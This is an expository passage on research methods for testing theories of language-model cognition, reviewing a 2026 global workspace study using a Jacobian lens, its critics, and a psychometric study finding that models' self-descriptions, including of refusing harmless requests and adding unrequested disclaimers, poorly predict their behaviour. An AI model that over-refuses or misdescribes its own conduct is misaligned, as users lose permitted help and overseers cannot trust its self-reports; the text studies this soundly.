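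If a language model does the labelling, the rule should name that model and give the full prompt. The researcher can then repeat the analysis with a few other models and prompts and publish every result. People should also label a random sample, so that readers can see how often the model's labels differ from the human ones.

She should also report every finding she considered and every label she couldn't match to one. Munteanu's table would then include a row for frustration, marked either as a miss or as a match under a rule he had stated beforehand. He would also report that he proposes a match in the system card for only about six of his eighty-odd impulses, four in the table and two elsewhere in the paper. The lack of matches for the others wouldn't refute them, since Anthropic wasn't looking for them, but readers would see how much of the catalogue remains untested.

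To estimate how often a behaviour appears in transcripts, a researcher should use a random sample. If she draws 300 conversations at random and finds two appeals to authority, she can report a rate of about 0.7%, with a wide margin of error. If she finds none, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a behaviour that occurs in 1% of conversations would be missing from a sample of 300 only about 5% of the time. She can still use vivid examples to illustrate the result, as long as she tells readers how she chose them.

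### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates how many matches would occur by chance with the same labels and judges. For example, a theorist might predict which of ten findings each of ten labels goes with.

1. Judges who don't know her predictions look at all 100 combinations of a label and a finding, and mark the ones that fit.
2. She counts how many of her ten predicted pairs they marked.
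3. A computer shuffles the labels among the findings at random and counts the marked pairs again. It does this 10,000 times.
4. She works out how often a shuffled pairing did at least as well as hers.

If the judges marked six of her pairs, and only 100 of the 10,000 shuffles reached six, luck would produce a result this good about 1% of the time. Vague labels don't help her in this test, because a label that fits every finding still fits after a shuffle and so raises her score and the shuffled scores equally.

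The test needs more than a few pairs. Three labels can be matched to three findings in only six ways, so random matching would produce a perfect score on a table the size of Munteanu's one time in six. With five labels and five findings there are 120 possible arrangements, so a perfect score would be fairly strong evidence that the pairing was better than random.

A shuffle cannot correct for a pairing that someone made after seeing the findings. Munteanu chose his impulses because they seemed to fit, so they might well fit better than a random arrangement even if the catalogue were arbitrary. A fairer test would repeat his search with invented features, such as boredom, envy and haste, mixed in with the real ones. People who couldn't tell which were which would search the whole catalogue for a match for each feature. If they matched the invented features as often as the real ones, the matches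 would be no evidence for the catalogue. The test would also replace the guess of 2% per label with a measured rate.

### What preregistration cannot fix

Preregistration lets other people check that the theorist did these things in the right order. Her dated record should include her catalogue, her matching rule, her coding prompt and the number of transcripts she will sample. Summerfield and colleagues recommend preregistration for research on scheming, along with adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together.

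Preregistration is unusually easy to get round when the subject is a language model. A psychologist would have to recruit and test people to learn her results before registering a study, but someone who studies a chatbot can run the whole experiment in an afternoon, register the result as her "prediction" and run it again. Even an honest researcher may already know what the model will do from months of ordinary conversations with it. A prediction is harder to test in advance if it concerns a model that does not exist yet. Munteanu could register which impulses should correspond to which features in Anthropic's next system card, although he could still guess that a new Claude model would resemble the old ones.

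Registering a loose rule also does not make it strict. If the theorist registers that a label matches when "a knowledgeable reader sees a clear connection", she can still decide almost freely what counts as a match. She could also register five versions of her study and publish only the one that worked, and readers would not notice unless they knew to look for the other four.

Preregistration also doesn't rule out the other rival explanations. A model that learned six kinds of reasoning from books will show them just as reliably in a preregistered study. If the start-up prompt names nullity anxiety, the model will keep reporting it whether or not anyone recorded that prediction beforehand.

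## Measurements built from the theory: the global workspace study of 2026

Preregistration doesn't help either if the measuring tool was built from the theory. Suppose the six-category researcher looks for deduction inside a model. She records its internal activity, picks the patterns that most reliably make it write "therefore", and calls them its deduction patterns. She then reports that the deduction patterns make the model write "therefore". Registering this prediction a year earlier would not make it evidence, because she chose the patterns for having that effect.

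A measurement is circular when a tool selects things for having some property and the researcher then counts that property as a discovery. If the selection guarantees the result, the result is certain whether or not the theory is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose a researcher studying deduction selects patterns in a model by their link to the word "therefore". That link is not a discovery, but the patterns may have other properties that she did not select for. If she suppressed the patterns and the model started to accept invalid arguments, even in answers that never contain "therefore", she would have evidence about deduction.

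A study Anthropic published in July 2026 contains results of both kinds, and some that are hard to classify. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that Claude has developed something like the workspace that global workspace theory attributes to the human brain.

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s to explain why we are aware of only some of what our brains do. It holds that the brain consists largely of specialised processors, for tasks such as recognising faces or keeping our balance, which work in parallel and without awareness. We become aware of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that sends it to all the processors, so that we can talk about it and reason with it. The workspace holds very little at a time. In the version that Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache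 and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed, entry is all-or-none. A strong enough stimulus triggers a sudden surge of activity across the brain, which they call ignition, while the response to a slightly weaker stimulus dies away. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), ignition could explain why people sometimes notice one target and miss the next, since the first can prevent the second from triggering it.

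The theory is about which information we have access to. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model with a workspace would feel anything.

### How the Jacobian lens works

A language model represents each token as a vector, which it updates in a series of layers. At the last layer, it multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token that could come next. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know what the vectors in the middle layers would make the model output.

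Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how the vector at the last layer changes if the vector at an earlier layer changes slightly. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities. They computed it for 1,000 pieces of text and took the average:

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

Here h is the vector at the chosen layer, and h′ is the vector at the last layer for the same token or any later one. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves the general tendency.

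Multiplying J by the matrix that scores tokens gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later. Researchers can read a layer by listing the tokens whose directions are most active. They can also edit the layer. For example, they can swap the amounts of activity along the "Spanish" and "French" directions and leave everything else unchanged.

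There are more of these directions than there are numbers in the vector, so adding up enough of them could reproduce any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activity that a few directions, usually at most 25, can add up to.

### From reports to silent reasoning

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was near the top of the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, it answered "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues from this that the J-space does not merely record a decision made elsewhere. That is true, but the lens picks directions because they change what the model says, so changing them should be expected to have some effect. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge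 that they expected some such relationship because of how the lens is constructed.

Their experiments on silent reasoning are more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, but it never outputs the word. "Spider" appeared in the lens in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the replacement produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

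The selection rule doesn't guarantee this. A direction chosen because it makes the model say "ant" might have done nothing else. The "ant" direction might also have contained a little of "6", but then exchanging the concepts should have taken effect at the same depth as exchanging the answers directly, and it took effect about 17% earlier.

The team also checked whether activity outside the J-space could have the same effect. They built a vector for each hidden concept without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the concept. They then split each vector into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it, and exchanged each part separately. A similar experiment tested which item the model names when it is asked to think of one.

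| What they exchanged | Model reports the new item | Model gives the answer that fits the new concept |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Rest, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

(The first column of results counts an item among the model's five most likely answers as a success, while the second requires the answer to come first.)

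The first column mostly follows from how the lens works. It splits a vector into a part that drives speech and a part that doesn't, so the second part should have little effect on speech. The second column could easily have come out differently. The part inside the J-space held only about 10 to 15% of the variation in each concept vector, yet it redirected the reasoning more than twice as often as the rest.

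The last row is harder to interpret. Holding the J-space at its original values also keeps the old concept active, which may make the original answer more likely. The drop from 28% to 6% therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the vector works only through the J-space.

### What the model can do without it

Global workspace theory predicts that well-practised tasks can go on without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight passages, one of them in Spanish, and four kinds of task. In each task, they swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language while the model read the question.

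After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model said that the Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the lens in all four tasks, so someone who read only the lens would have wrongly concluded that the model relied on "Spanish" in every task.

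The most convincing example concerns line lengths. To wrap text at a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters a line contains. While Sonnet 4.5 wrapped text in eleven passages, almost no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long one line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

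When then asked for the first letter of the count, the model answered "F", and after the exchange it answered "S". The lens picks out words a model might say, so it should show a number when the model is about to say one. That reason didn't apply when the answer was a letter, but the lens showed numbers at even more places in the text than before.

In a broader test, the team removed the ten most active directions at every token across a band of layers. In the heaviest version, the model's accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to near zero, and its summaries, translations and sonnets were worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. It could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. On a set of school mathematics problems, the removal did much less damage when the model wrote out its working, perhaps because it had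 less to store internally.

This removal is weaker evidence of selectivity than the exchange of languages, which made the same edit in every task. To avoid damaging speech directly, the researchers spared the directions of the ten tokens that the model was most likely to say next. This was sensible, but it also protected the words that fluent text needs while leaving hidden steps such as "spider" open to removal.

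### Capacity and broadcast

The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activity at any layer of Claude. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that directions chosen by averaging Jacobians can explain arbitrarily much or arbitrarily little of that variation, so the small share is a fact about Claude and not a consequence of the lens's method.

The number of things the J-space can hold is less clear. About 25 directions are typically active at once, but several may express one idea. After the model had read only a few items from a list of 80 related words, nearly the whole list appeared in the lens, including words the model had not reached yet. Gurnee and colleagues think the model was representing the category rather than remembering the items. When the words were unrelated, only about six were present at a time across all the workspace layers, and one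 or two in any single layer.

The selection rule comes closest to building in the property of broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next layer amplified lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. But the mathematical analysis shows that the lens favours directions whose effects grow as they pass through later layers and stay consistent from one text to another, so a search for such directions is likely to find some that the next layer amplifies.

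As a control, the team rotated the whole set of lens directions at random and looked for attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) that relayed the rotated set. They found none that relayed it nearly as well as the best heads relayed the real set. But the rotation also removes the advantage that the selection gave the real directions, so the comparison can't be used to measure how much of the result that advantage explains. A closer control would use directions that later layers amplify just as strongly but that aren't connected to particular words.

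Another experiment tested broadcast by its effects. When the researchers exchanged "France" for "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, the model gave the right answer for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such exchanges succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. This was a riskier test than measuring amplification, and the theory only partly passed it.

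### The test that Dehaene and Naccache asked for

Anthropic showed Dehaene and Naccache drafts of the study in May and June 2026 and invited their comments. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark in research on consciousness. They accept that the J-space resembles the human workspace in five ways: its contents can be reported, it is limited and selective, it has unusually broad connections, many processes can use the same content, and it supports deliberate reasoning while automatic processing goes on elsewhere. They observe that Anthropic built the J-space to capture reportability. Finding reportability there therefore does not test the theory, so only the other four similarities are possible evidence.

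The researchers also list differences between the human brain and Claude. They expect the brain's workspace to have its own type of neuron, with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same units that do everything else. Loops of activity sustain the human workspace, but a language model passes information through its layers in only one direction. They note that Claude also lacks a body and a lasting memory of its conversations.

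The 25 active directions also worried them, because most estimates of human working memory are around three or four items. They suggested that the lens inflates the number, and they welcomed the later figures of about six unrelated words in total and one or two per layer. They may be right about the lens, but the human estimate falls between the two new figures, and nobody had said beforehand which of the two should be compared with it.

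Above all, they wrote that the study had yet to demonstrate ignition. In their first draft, they suggested showing a model images of increasing contrast to see whether the J-space switches on suddenly while activity in earlier layers rises gradually. At the threshold, the same image should enter the J-space only some of the time. They also predicted that holding one idea in mind would interfere with considering another.

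Gurnee and colleagues then ran a version of this test with words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the country's vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied the proportions from all of one country to all of the other. In the early layers, the model's activity roughly followed the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, the activity was close to that for one country or the other, and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. With an equal mixture, it still tended to be close to that for one country in some sentences and the other country in the rest.

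The result meets Worrall's condition of use-novelty, because nobody had designed the lens to find abrupt switches. Dehaene and Naccache had described ignition in people long before Claude existed, and they asked for the test before they saw these results. The depth of the switch is also impressive, because the switch could have happened elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues had already used other statistics to place the start of the workspace at about 38% depth, and they first measured the switch without the lens.

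But the test differed slightly from the one in the draft, where a fading image would show whether a weak stimulus stays out of the workspace. The study instead used a mixture of France and China, which shows that the model settles on one reading of an ambiguous word. It might do that without any workspace. Gurnee and colleagues cite Janiak and colleagues, who found that the middle layers of language models respond in stable regions with sharp boundaries when one input gradually changes into another. An abrupt switch was therefore fairly likely even if the workspace theory is wrong about Claude.

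The switch also appeared in the model's activity as a whole, although it developed somewhat sooner in the J-space. Since the J-space accounts for so little of that activity, much of the switching probably happened outside it. This makes the result less specific to the J-space, but it needn't count against the theory, because ignition in the brain also boosts the circuits that first processed the stimulus.

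The two teams also exchanged drafts and queries during the work, which gave both more freedom than a preregistered test would have. Dehaene discloses that Claude Opus 4.8 helped him with the first draft of the commentary, so even the request for the test may not have been wholly independent of Claude.

The prediction about interference was less well supported. The model could represent two concepts at once, but it had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while also representing something else. Dehaene and Naccache describe the drop in performance as moderate and say it is unclear whether the model's limits resemble human ones.

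Dehaene and Naccache also proposed tests based on research on people. For example, people can learn without awareness that one stimulus predicts another if the two overlap in time, but they need awareness if a gap of a second or two separates them. Jack Lindsey, who supervised the Anthropic study, adapted this into a test using sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that "violin" at the start always means "river" at the end. In preliminary results, which Dehaene and Naccache report without figures, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when it followed immediately. If the result holds up, it will be better evidence than the mixed countries, because it is harder to find another reason for the length of the gap to matter.

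A further test required the model to hold back an obvious answer. The model read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name the country in one task and a different country in the other. Removing the "France" direction from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it failed to avoid France about five times as often. Removing it from later layers just made France less likely in both tasks. Under the theory, deliberate avoidance should need the workspace, and only the result from the early layers fit that prediction.

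### Erik Hoel's objections

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks that the study is built on a theory that cannot be falsified. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, he argues that to test a theory of consciousness, researchers must compare what the theory predicts about a person's experience with what they infer about it independently, usually from the person's reports. If the theory says that conscious contents are whatever the person can report, the prediction and the inference come from the same source and can never disagree.

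This is a strong objection to using the J-space to find out what Claude is conscious of, because the lens lists what the model is disposed to say, and the model's reports would then confirm that list. The objection has less force against the claim that the J-space supports reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues built their concept vectors without the lens, and they could have found that the part outside the J-space had most of the effect on the model's reasoning.

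Even so, in the experiments that edit Claude's reasoning, success is measured by what the model then writes. A tool that selects directions for their influence on text has an advantage in all of them, including the one about spiders. To remove that advantage, researchers need control edits that disturb the output just as much but should not produce the predicted answer. Random directions of equal size, which Gurnee and colleagues often used, may disturb the output less.

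*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) includes a control of this kind, in which lens directions were edited in Minerva-7B, an open model, on prompts that contained a false assumption. Edits along the predicted direction corrected 11 answers. Edits along another word's direction disturbed the output as much but corrected none, and edits along random or unrelated directions also corrected none. However, the set had only 25 prompts, 18 of them similarly worded, and the paper warns that its automatic scoring of this step was unreliable. It concludes that the lens is more useful for reading a model than for changing it.

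Hoel's second objection concerns where the workspace ends. Gurnee and colleagues divide the model into an early "sensory" part, a workspace from about 38% to 92% of its depth, and a final "motor" part in which the lens mostly shows the next word. They admit that drawing the boundary between the workspace and the motor part was "somewhat post-hoc" and that they have no principled definition of the difference between the two. Hoel replies that without this boundary, the workspace would just be whatever the model is about to say.

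He is right that the late boundary lacks independent support, since the experiment with mixed countries supports only the early one. But leaving out the last layers made the reasoning experiments harder to pass, because edits close to the output can force an answer without any reasoning.

Hoel also offers a simpler account of each result. Ignition may just be the model settling on an interpretation, and broadcast may only mean that later layers tend to use information the model is likely to report. The J-space as a whole could be the output gradually taking shape. An AI researcher who commented on his article goes further, saying that any network that has to carry out several steps efficiently would store intermediate results in a form that many components can read, which would make the word "workspace" redundant.

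If the J-space were just an early form of the output, the tool that best predicts the output should also be best at finding its contents. Gurnee and colleagues compared their lens with the tuned lens, an older tool trained to predict a model's output from each layer. The tuned lens predicted the output better at every depth, but it was worse at finding hidden steps in all six sets of prompts. When the hidden step was "Mars" and the answer was "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from early on and mostly missed "Mars".

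A third tool, the logit lens, reads each layer as though it were the last. Hoel points out that it captures much of the same structure as the Jacobian lens, and he takes this as a sign that both just measure what the model can report. Both tools do start from the output, so their agreement is little evidence for or against a workspace.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the sensitivities behind the lens are concentrated, partly in the effect of each token's vector on the output at that same token. It proposes leaving out these effects to make the lens less dependent on immediate speech, in the hope of keeping only longer-lasting concepts. If the spider experiment worked as well with this version, Hoel's suggestion that the J-space is the output being formed would be less plausible.

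The commenter's account, efficient reuse, is much harder to rule out because it predicts hidden steps, flexible use and selective damage, as the workspace theory does. The likelihood ratio between the two accounts is therefore close to 1 for these results. The commenter says sharp ignition would distinguish them, which is another reason to run the test with fading images.

### Looking for the workspace in other models

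Hoel's last objection is that most models may not have the three-part structure. Gurnee and colleagues compared the arrangement of the lens directions at every pair of layers. In Sonnet 4.5, they found three blocks of similar layers, with fairly sharp edges. Hoel thinks this is one of the study's most important results, because the researchers calculated the lens separately for each layer and nothing in the calculation forces neighbouring layers to agree.

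Someone at the AI company Prime Intellect then ran what appears to be Anthropic's own code on a range of open models. Hoel reports that the sharp three-part structure did not appear. Yet many of these models can also reason in several steps, and people talking to them might not be able to tell them from Claude. Hoel asks what explains these models' abilities if a workspace explains Claude's. He describes the analysis as early and inexact and doesn't want to rely on it heavily.

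Gurnee and colleagues had already written that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that showing only some of the layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are. Their experiments on hidden steps did work in three Claude models, but Anthropic made all three. The sharp blocks are therefore weak evidence for a workspace in language models generally, and may partly reflect how Anthropic built or sampled Sonnet 4.5.

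Other researchers have since extended the search. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* looks for a workspace in models that process images as well as text, where Dehaene and Naccache thought their test would work best. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines whether the workspace layers survive in models with recurrence, which the theory's founders found missing in Claude. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) proposes a causal protocol for verifying that a language model computes through a workspace.

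*The Ignition Index* (2026) proposes comparing transformers, the design behind most language models, with a rival design called Mamba. In a transformer, any token can draw on any earlier one, depending on what they contain. Mamba lacks this kind of routing. If global broadcast depends on it, transformers should show sharper ignition than Mamba. The comparison provides a control condition that a study of Claude alone lacks. A sharp switch in both designs would suggest that ignition is just how trained networks handle ambiguous inputs.

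It is not yet clear what the missing blocks mean. The Prime Intellect analysis compared the arrangement of lens directions, and a model might use those directions for reasoning even if they don't fall into three neat groups. Researchers could test this by swapping "spider" for "ant" in the same open models. If the answer changed from 8 to 6 as often in models without the blocks as in models with them, the three-part structure would be unnecessary for this kind of reasoning. If the swap worked only where the blocks were sharp, Anthropic's account would have passed a test whose result could not have come from its measuring tool alone.

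## Checking several methods and several categories together

The lens experiments were most convincing when concept vectors built without the lens gave the same answer. The researcher with six categories could likewise measure each one in two ways. But two methods can also agree because both pick up something other than the category.

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of an attribute and a method. When classmates rate a pupil's honesty, the score depends partly on the pupil's honesty and partly on how classmates rate people. We can't separate these two influences by measuring one attribute with one method. They therefore proposed measuring several attributes by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

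### A matrix with two categories and two methods

Suppose the researcher gives a model 100 kinds of problem and scores it on each for deduction and self-correction. In one method, coders rate how much of each they see in the model's text. The other method intervenes in the reasoning. For deduction, she changes a premise and records how often the conclusion changes as logic requires. For self-correction, she slips an error into the model's working and records how often the model repairs it. The correlations might look like this (the numbers are invented):

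| | Deduction, rated | Self-correction, rated | Deduction, tested | Self-correction, tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction, rated | (.90) | | | |
| Self-correction, rated | .30 | (.85) | | |
| Deduction, tested | .60 | .15 | (.80) | |
| Self-correction, tested | .10 | .55 | .25 | (.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

Rated deduction should correlate with tested deduction, and rated self-correction with tested self-correction. Here those correlations are .60 and .55, which is evidence of convergent validity. For discriminant validity, they should also be higher than the correlations between different categories, whether measured by different methods (.15 and .10) or by the same method (.30 and .25). With three or more categories, she could also check whether the categories relate to one another in the same way under each method.

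Suppose an LLM judge both rates the transcripts and decides whether the model passed each test, and it gives high marks to anything that looks careful. Rated and tested deduction might then correlate at .50 even if the judge cannot recognise deduction. A researcher who reported only that figure would claim convergent validity. The full correlation matrix would show that rated deduction also correlates at .50 with tested self-correction.

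We can see why by supposing that each score depends on its category with weight a and on the judge's general impression with weight m, and that the categories and the impression are unrelated to one another. Then, for scores from different methods:

correlation for the same category = a² + m²

correlation for different categories = m²

Subtracting the second from the first leaves a², the part due to the category. In the table above, this is about .45. With the undiscriminating judge it is .50 − .50, or zero.

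The subtraction can mislead if the categories are themselves related. The .15 in the table might mean that the two methods overlap, or that problems that require deduction also require self-correction. Even a correlation of zero could arise because a negative relation between the categories cancels out an overlap between the methods. Campbell and Fiske therefore hoped only for evidence of relative validity, meaning that two measurements of an attribute share something beyond what their methods share.

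One of their examples concerns the theory that people have a general attitude to authority. In interviews, people's attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated .64, as the theory predicts. The researchers had also measured both attitudes with a checklist of traits. The interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss correlated −.10, so at least one of them was not measuring that attitude. The .64 may have reflected little more than how people talk in interviews.

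Self-descriptions can fail in the same way. In another study, officers and their subordinates both rated the officers' leadership on 11 kinds of behaviour. The two ratings of the same behaviour agreed more closely than ratings of different behaviours for only one of the 11, and even that correlation was only .29.

### What models say about themselves and what they do

Language models describe themselves consistently, but earlier studies found that their answers to personality questionnaires did little to predict their behaviour. Those studies used questionnaires written for people, so human traits might have been the wrong categories for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for.

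Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time. Contreras then applied factor analysis to the 240 items that were statements to agree or disagree with. Factor analysis finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. It produced five such groups, called factors, which retained 100 of the statements.

The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the items in a group are with one another, was at least .93 out of a maximum of 1 for every factor. The factors from the first 15 runs had a similarity of at least .957 to those from the last 15, and psychologists usually treat .95 as showing that two factors are the same.

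To compare these self-reports with behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them on the five factors. Three LLM judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated the full set, except that no judge rated models from its own company. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges |
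|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, engages | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses unclear requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | Original, opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | Adds preambles, disclaimers, offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Humans and judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were largely unrelated to the human ratings (mean .09, 95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

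Unreliable human ratings might explain some of this, since a noisy measurement can't correlate strongly with anything. Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings at between .31 and .62, which would cap the correlations with self-report at between .55 and .78. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings, yet its correlation was −.14. After he corrected for unreliability, only verbosity had a substantial correlation (.71), and its uncorrected interval included zero.

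The problem also appears without human raters. Models that described themselves as verbose hardly wrote more words than the others (a correlation of .12). Even two kinds of self-report disagreed. Scores on the sixty items where the model chose what it would do in a scenario were almost unrelated to scores on statements about the same tendencies (an average correlation of −.07).

The human ratings are limited evidence because they cover only 20 requests, and only four of those gave the models much reason to be guarded. On those four, self-reported guardedness correlated .35 with human ratings, but there were only six to nine ratings per model.

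### When a judge and a self-report share a bias

The responsiveness figures are the most worrying for anyone who uses LLM judges. If Contreras had relied on the judges alone, he could have reported a correlation of .53 and called the scale valid. With human ratings of the same models, the correlation was only .18.

To see whether something besides responsiveness connects the judges with the self-reports, he used a simple bound. Suppose responsiveness is the only thing that the three measurements have in common, and that self-report, judges and humans correlate with it at a, b and c, none of them negative. The correlations between them should then be:

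self-report and humans = ac

self-report and judges = ab

judges and humans = bc

Multiplying the last two gives ab²c, which cannot exceed ac because b cannot exceed 1. The correlation between self-report and humans should therefore be at least the product of the other two correlations, .32 before rounding, but the observed value was .18.

Chance could explain the shortfall. Noise in the human ratings would not explain it by itself, because noise lowers c, which appears on both sides. The uncertainty in a weak correlation is roughly 1/√n, or .2 for 25 models, and the interval for the .18 alone runs from −.21 to .46. The observed shortfall is .14, but its interval runs from a shortfall of .36 to an excess of .07, so a single common factor remains possible. Halving the uncertainty would take about 100 reasonably independent models, which is difficult when one company's models share data and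 training methods.

Comparing .53 with .18 directly gives a p-value of .042, but this is one of five such comparisons and would not remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Contreras also reports that an earlier version of his analysis seemed to rule out a single common factor, but he had forgotten to reverse the scores of items that count against a factor. After he fixed this, the result was only suggestive.

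If the pattern is real, post-training may have taught models similar ideas of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model would then use these ideas both to describe itself and to judge other models. Psychologists call this shared method variance. The correlation between self-report and judges did not fall when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so the shared ideas needn't be as simple as a preference for long answers. Comparing the judges with one another wouldn't reveal the problem, because they might all have learned the same ideas.

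A theorist might ask a model how it reasons, then have LLM judges look for the same processes in its transcripts. The model could give the same answers in every interview, and the judges could agree with one another, even if neither method measured how the model reasons.

Some measurements do predict behaviour. Lin describes a test by Ma and colleagues that scores a model's positive or negative associations with 5,000 neutral words instead of asking the model to describe itself. The scores correlated more than .85 with the sentiment of text the model later wrote. This success is narrow, because both measurements concern the emotional tone of words, but it shows that a low correlation like Contreras's is not inevitable.

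### Good validity from one questionnaire

*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion. The researchers tested the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory that people adopt a technology when they find it useful and easy to use. Their questionnaire had 13 statements about product recommendations on Amazon, covering usefulness, ease of use and the intention to buy. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 each completed it 500 times, and 248 people also completed it. The paper reports good convergent validity for every model except LLaMA-2, and good discriminant validity for all four.

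Convergent and discriminant validity have narrower meanings here than in Campbell and Fiske's work. Li and colleagues use "convergent validity" to mean that answers to statements about the same thing correlate. For example, GPT-4o's answers had Cronbach's alphas of .91 to .96. They use "discriminant validity" to mean that answers within each group of statements are more closely related to each other than to answers in the other groups. These checks are standard in research on technology use, but here they all rely on one questionnaire. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the study measures three attributes with one method, so agreement within it is closer to reliability than to convergent validity.

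The way the models filled in the questionnaire may also have made their answers more coherent. The researchers chose the first question and its answer at random. The model then answered the remaining questions in random order, with all the earlier answers visible. If the random answer was that recommendations are easy to understand, a model continuing the conversation sensibly would also say that they are easy to learn. Lin warns that such consistency can be a property of the conversation rather than evidence for an underlying attribute.

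A model could do this without having memorised the questionnaire. Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, reconstructed much of the Technology Acceptance Model from unrelated newspaper articles by analysing which words occur together. They also report that real survey data fit the theory significantly better, so the theory reflects more than how English words are used. But a system with information only about word use could still reproduce much of it.

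Language models can also predict how scores on different questionnaires correlate. Austin et al. (2025) gave ChatGPT the names and items of seven psychological scales, and descriptions of what two more were meant to measure, then asked it to predict how each of the nine would correlate with a range of others. Its predictions correlated between .86 and .96 with the correlations found in people. For a scale of patience whose results were not online, the figure was .88. A model that can predict these correlations can presumably also produce them in its own answers to the questionnaires.

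The comparison with people is weaker than the paper suggests. Li and colleagues conclude that the models resemble people because usefulness and ease of use both had positive, statistically significant links to the intention to buy. But in the human data, ease of use had a much stronger link than usefulness (.65 against .22), while in all four models usefulness had the stronger link (.46 against .30 in GPT-4o). A stricter rule, requiring the same factor to matter more in both people and models, would have counted this as a mismatch.

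The study does support a modest claim about psychological reasoning, that some models know roughly how people's answers to such questions are related. Knowledge of language is part of that ability, so it isn't a rival explanation. It would be a rival explanation for the claim that GPT-4o finds product recommendations useful. The researchers could test that claim with a different method by letting the models shop and checking whether those that rate recommendations as useful follow them more often.

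Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, so researchers have to judge how different the second method must be. *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity*, a rule for research on which parts of a model carry out a task, requires methods from different families of evidence, so two ways of disabling components count as one method. The project behind the rule compared an analysis of a model's weights with an estimate of each component's effect on the output, and the two picked out almost entirely different components. Under the rule, researchers should report such a disagreement as a finding and not quietly choose the method they prefer.

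### What each explanation predicts

The table below compares the theory and its rivals on the main tests. The theory is the causal claim that the six categories name real processes inside the model. The other rows assume this claim is false.

| If the match comes from | Sham taxonomies | Preregistered predictions against shuffled ones | Base model and neutral prompts | Independent second method | Theory removed from training text |
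|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The theory being true | Real one fits better | Predictions win | Match may stay or go | Same categories agree | Match may stay or go |
| Contamination | Real one fits better | Predictions win | Match stays | Little agreement | Match goes |
| Common origin | Real one fits better | Predictions win | Match stays | Little agreement | Match stays |
| Training or prompting | Real one fits better | Predictions win | Match goes | Little agreement | Match stays |
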